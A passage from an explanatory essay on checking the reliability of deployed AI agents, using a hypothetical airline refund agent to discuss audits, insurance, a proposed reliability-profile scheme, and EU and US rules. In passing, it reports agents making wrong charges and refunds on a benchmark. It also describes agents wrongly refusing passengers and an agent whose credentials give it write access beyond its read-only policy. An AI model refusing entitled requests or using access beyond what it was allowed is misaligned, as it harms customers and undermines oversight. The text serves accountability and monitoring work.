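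**Outside audits.** An independent auditor has less reason than the airline to prefer a good result, though she may want the airline's future business. She needs the agent's full records as well as its scores. The Princeton comment argues that researchers can't check agents for safety and rule-breaking without transcripts. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown the wrong charges and refunds that the Princeton team found on τ-bench. An audit also covers the agent only as it was when examined. One participant told NIST that outside evaluations are often one-off events, and a supplier could change the scaffold a week later.

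An insurer that pays for the agent's mistakes has a financial reason to find out how often they happen. It might demand random audits or a daily spending limit before it offers a policy. Insurance makes little sense for the routine overpayments of about $50,000 a month, because the airline's premiums would cover that amount plus the insurer's margin. It makes more sense for a rare disaster, such as thieves taking the full $75,000 daily limit for ten days, a loss of $750,000.

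Such insurance is hard to price. If such a theft happens once in 50 years, the expected loss is $15,000 a year, and if it happens once in five years, it is $150,000. An insurer with no history of claims can't tell which rate is right, and the agent's short record won't help, since a year without a theft is likely in both cases. Insurance also covers only the airline's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a passenger, the airline loses nothing unless she objects, so the insurer has no reason to look for such errors.

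### Agent reliability profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft that Hsu and colleagues circulated in September 2026, proposes a standard document for these checks. Each profile covers one deployed agent. It states the claim described earlier, names the accountable owner, and lists the changes after which the claim would no longer apply.

Before testing, the bank sets the minimum acceptable results, which the draft calls floors. If the airline used the scheme, it might require no payments to strangers' accounts in 3,000 test cases and at most 10% wrong decisions on bereavement requests. An agent that decides 95% of all requests correctly but gets 28% of bereavement requests wrong would fail. If the airline set the floor after seeing the results, it would be tempted to allow 30% wrong decisions so that the agent passed.

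Under the draft, a profile also reports success, consistency, robustness, rule-breaking and other measures separately instead of combining them into one score. A buyer who has to choose among ten agents may still want a ranking, and will probably make their own. Hsu's team allows comparative grades only where independent assessors have run the agents in the same test environment with hidden, changing scenarios. Such an environment is expensive to build, and it would differ from any one bank's real systems.

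Each profile also carries a level that tells readers who did the checking:

| Level | What happens | What a reader of the refund agent's profile would know |
|---|---|---|
| 1, asserted | The company compiles its documents and settings, and runs nothing | What the airline believes it has installed |
| 2, validated | The company tests the agent in its own environment | What the airline found when it looked |
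| 3, verified | A qualified outside assessor runs the same tests there | What somebody other than the airline found |

The agent's degree of autonomy, field of work, permitted actions and controls each get their own level, and the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an outside assessor had verified the first three but the airline had only described its controls on paper, the overall level would be 1.

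Even level 1 can expose mistakes, because the company has to compare its documents with its settings. An airline's policy may state that the agent can only read the booking database, for example, while the agent's password also lets it make changes. Level 2 would test what access the agent actually has. Similarly, if the logs show that clerks approve everything by reflex, the draft requires the company to classify the agent as more autonomous than its policy states. The draft suggests planting errors as one way to check whether clerks review what they approve.

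In the draft's two worked examples, a profile expires after one month, or sooner if one of the listed changes occurs. Monthly expiry would have limited the Claude Code problem in 2026 if the supplier had reported its changes or the monthly tests had been sensitive enough to detect them. Continuous change is still a weakness, and Hsu's team acknowledges that some risk remains between checks.

The scheme is also untested. Its designers still have to settle who counts as an independent assessor, how many times to repeat each test, and which measures predict real incidents. They acknowledge that banks and vendors will want favourable classifications, and that levels 1 and 2 are self-assessment. They plan to pilot the scheme with real deployments and are prepared to stop if profiles are costly to produce or useless for decisions. The proposal carefully specifies what a checkable claim should contain,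 but there is no evidence yet that it makes agents fail less often.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Providers must design these systems for an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions. After release, they must collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Companies that use the systems must monitor them and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

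The high-risk rules are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates from August 2026 and August 2027.

Airline refunds aren't on the Act's list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the refund agent even after 2027. For systems that do qualify, the Act leaves the appropriate level of accuracy to be decided case by case. Hsu and colleagues object that the Act regulates the process around an agent but doesn't measure how reliably the deployed agent works.

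American rules are narrower. Since 2023, New York City has required companies that use automated hiring tools to commission an annual independent audit, which compares how often the tool favours candidates of different sexes and ethnic groups. A tool that rejected good candidates equally often in every group would show no disparity, so the audit is weak evidence of accuracy. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. This category is meant for extreme dangers and wouldn't include errors such as wrong refunds. In April 2026, federal banking agencies issued new guidance on model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI. Hsu's team gives this exclusion as one reason for proposing profiles.

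If the refund agent wrongly refuses a passenger, she can still take the airline to a tribunal, as Jake Moffatt did. The tribunal can order the airline to pay her, but it rules only on her claim and has no reason to ask how many other passengers received the same answer.
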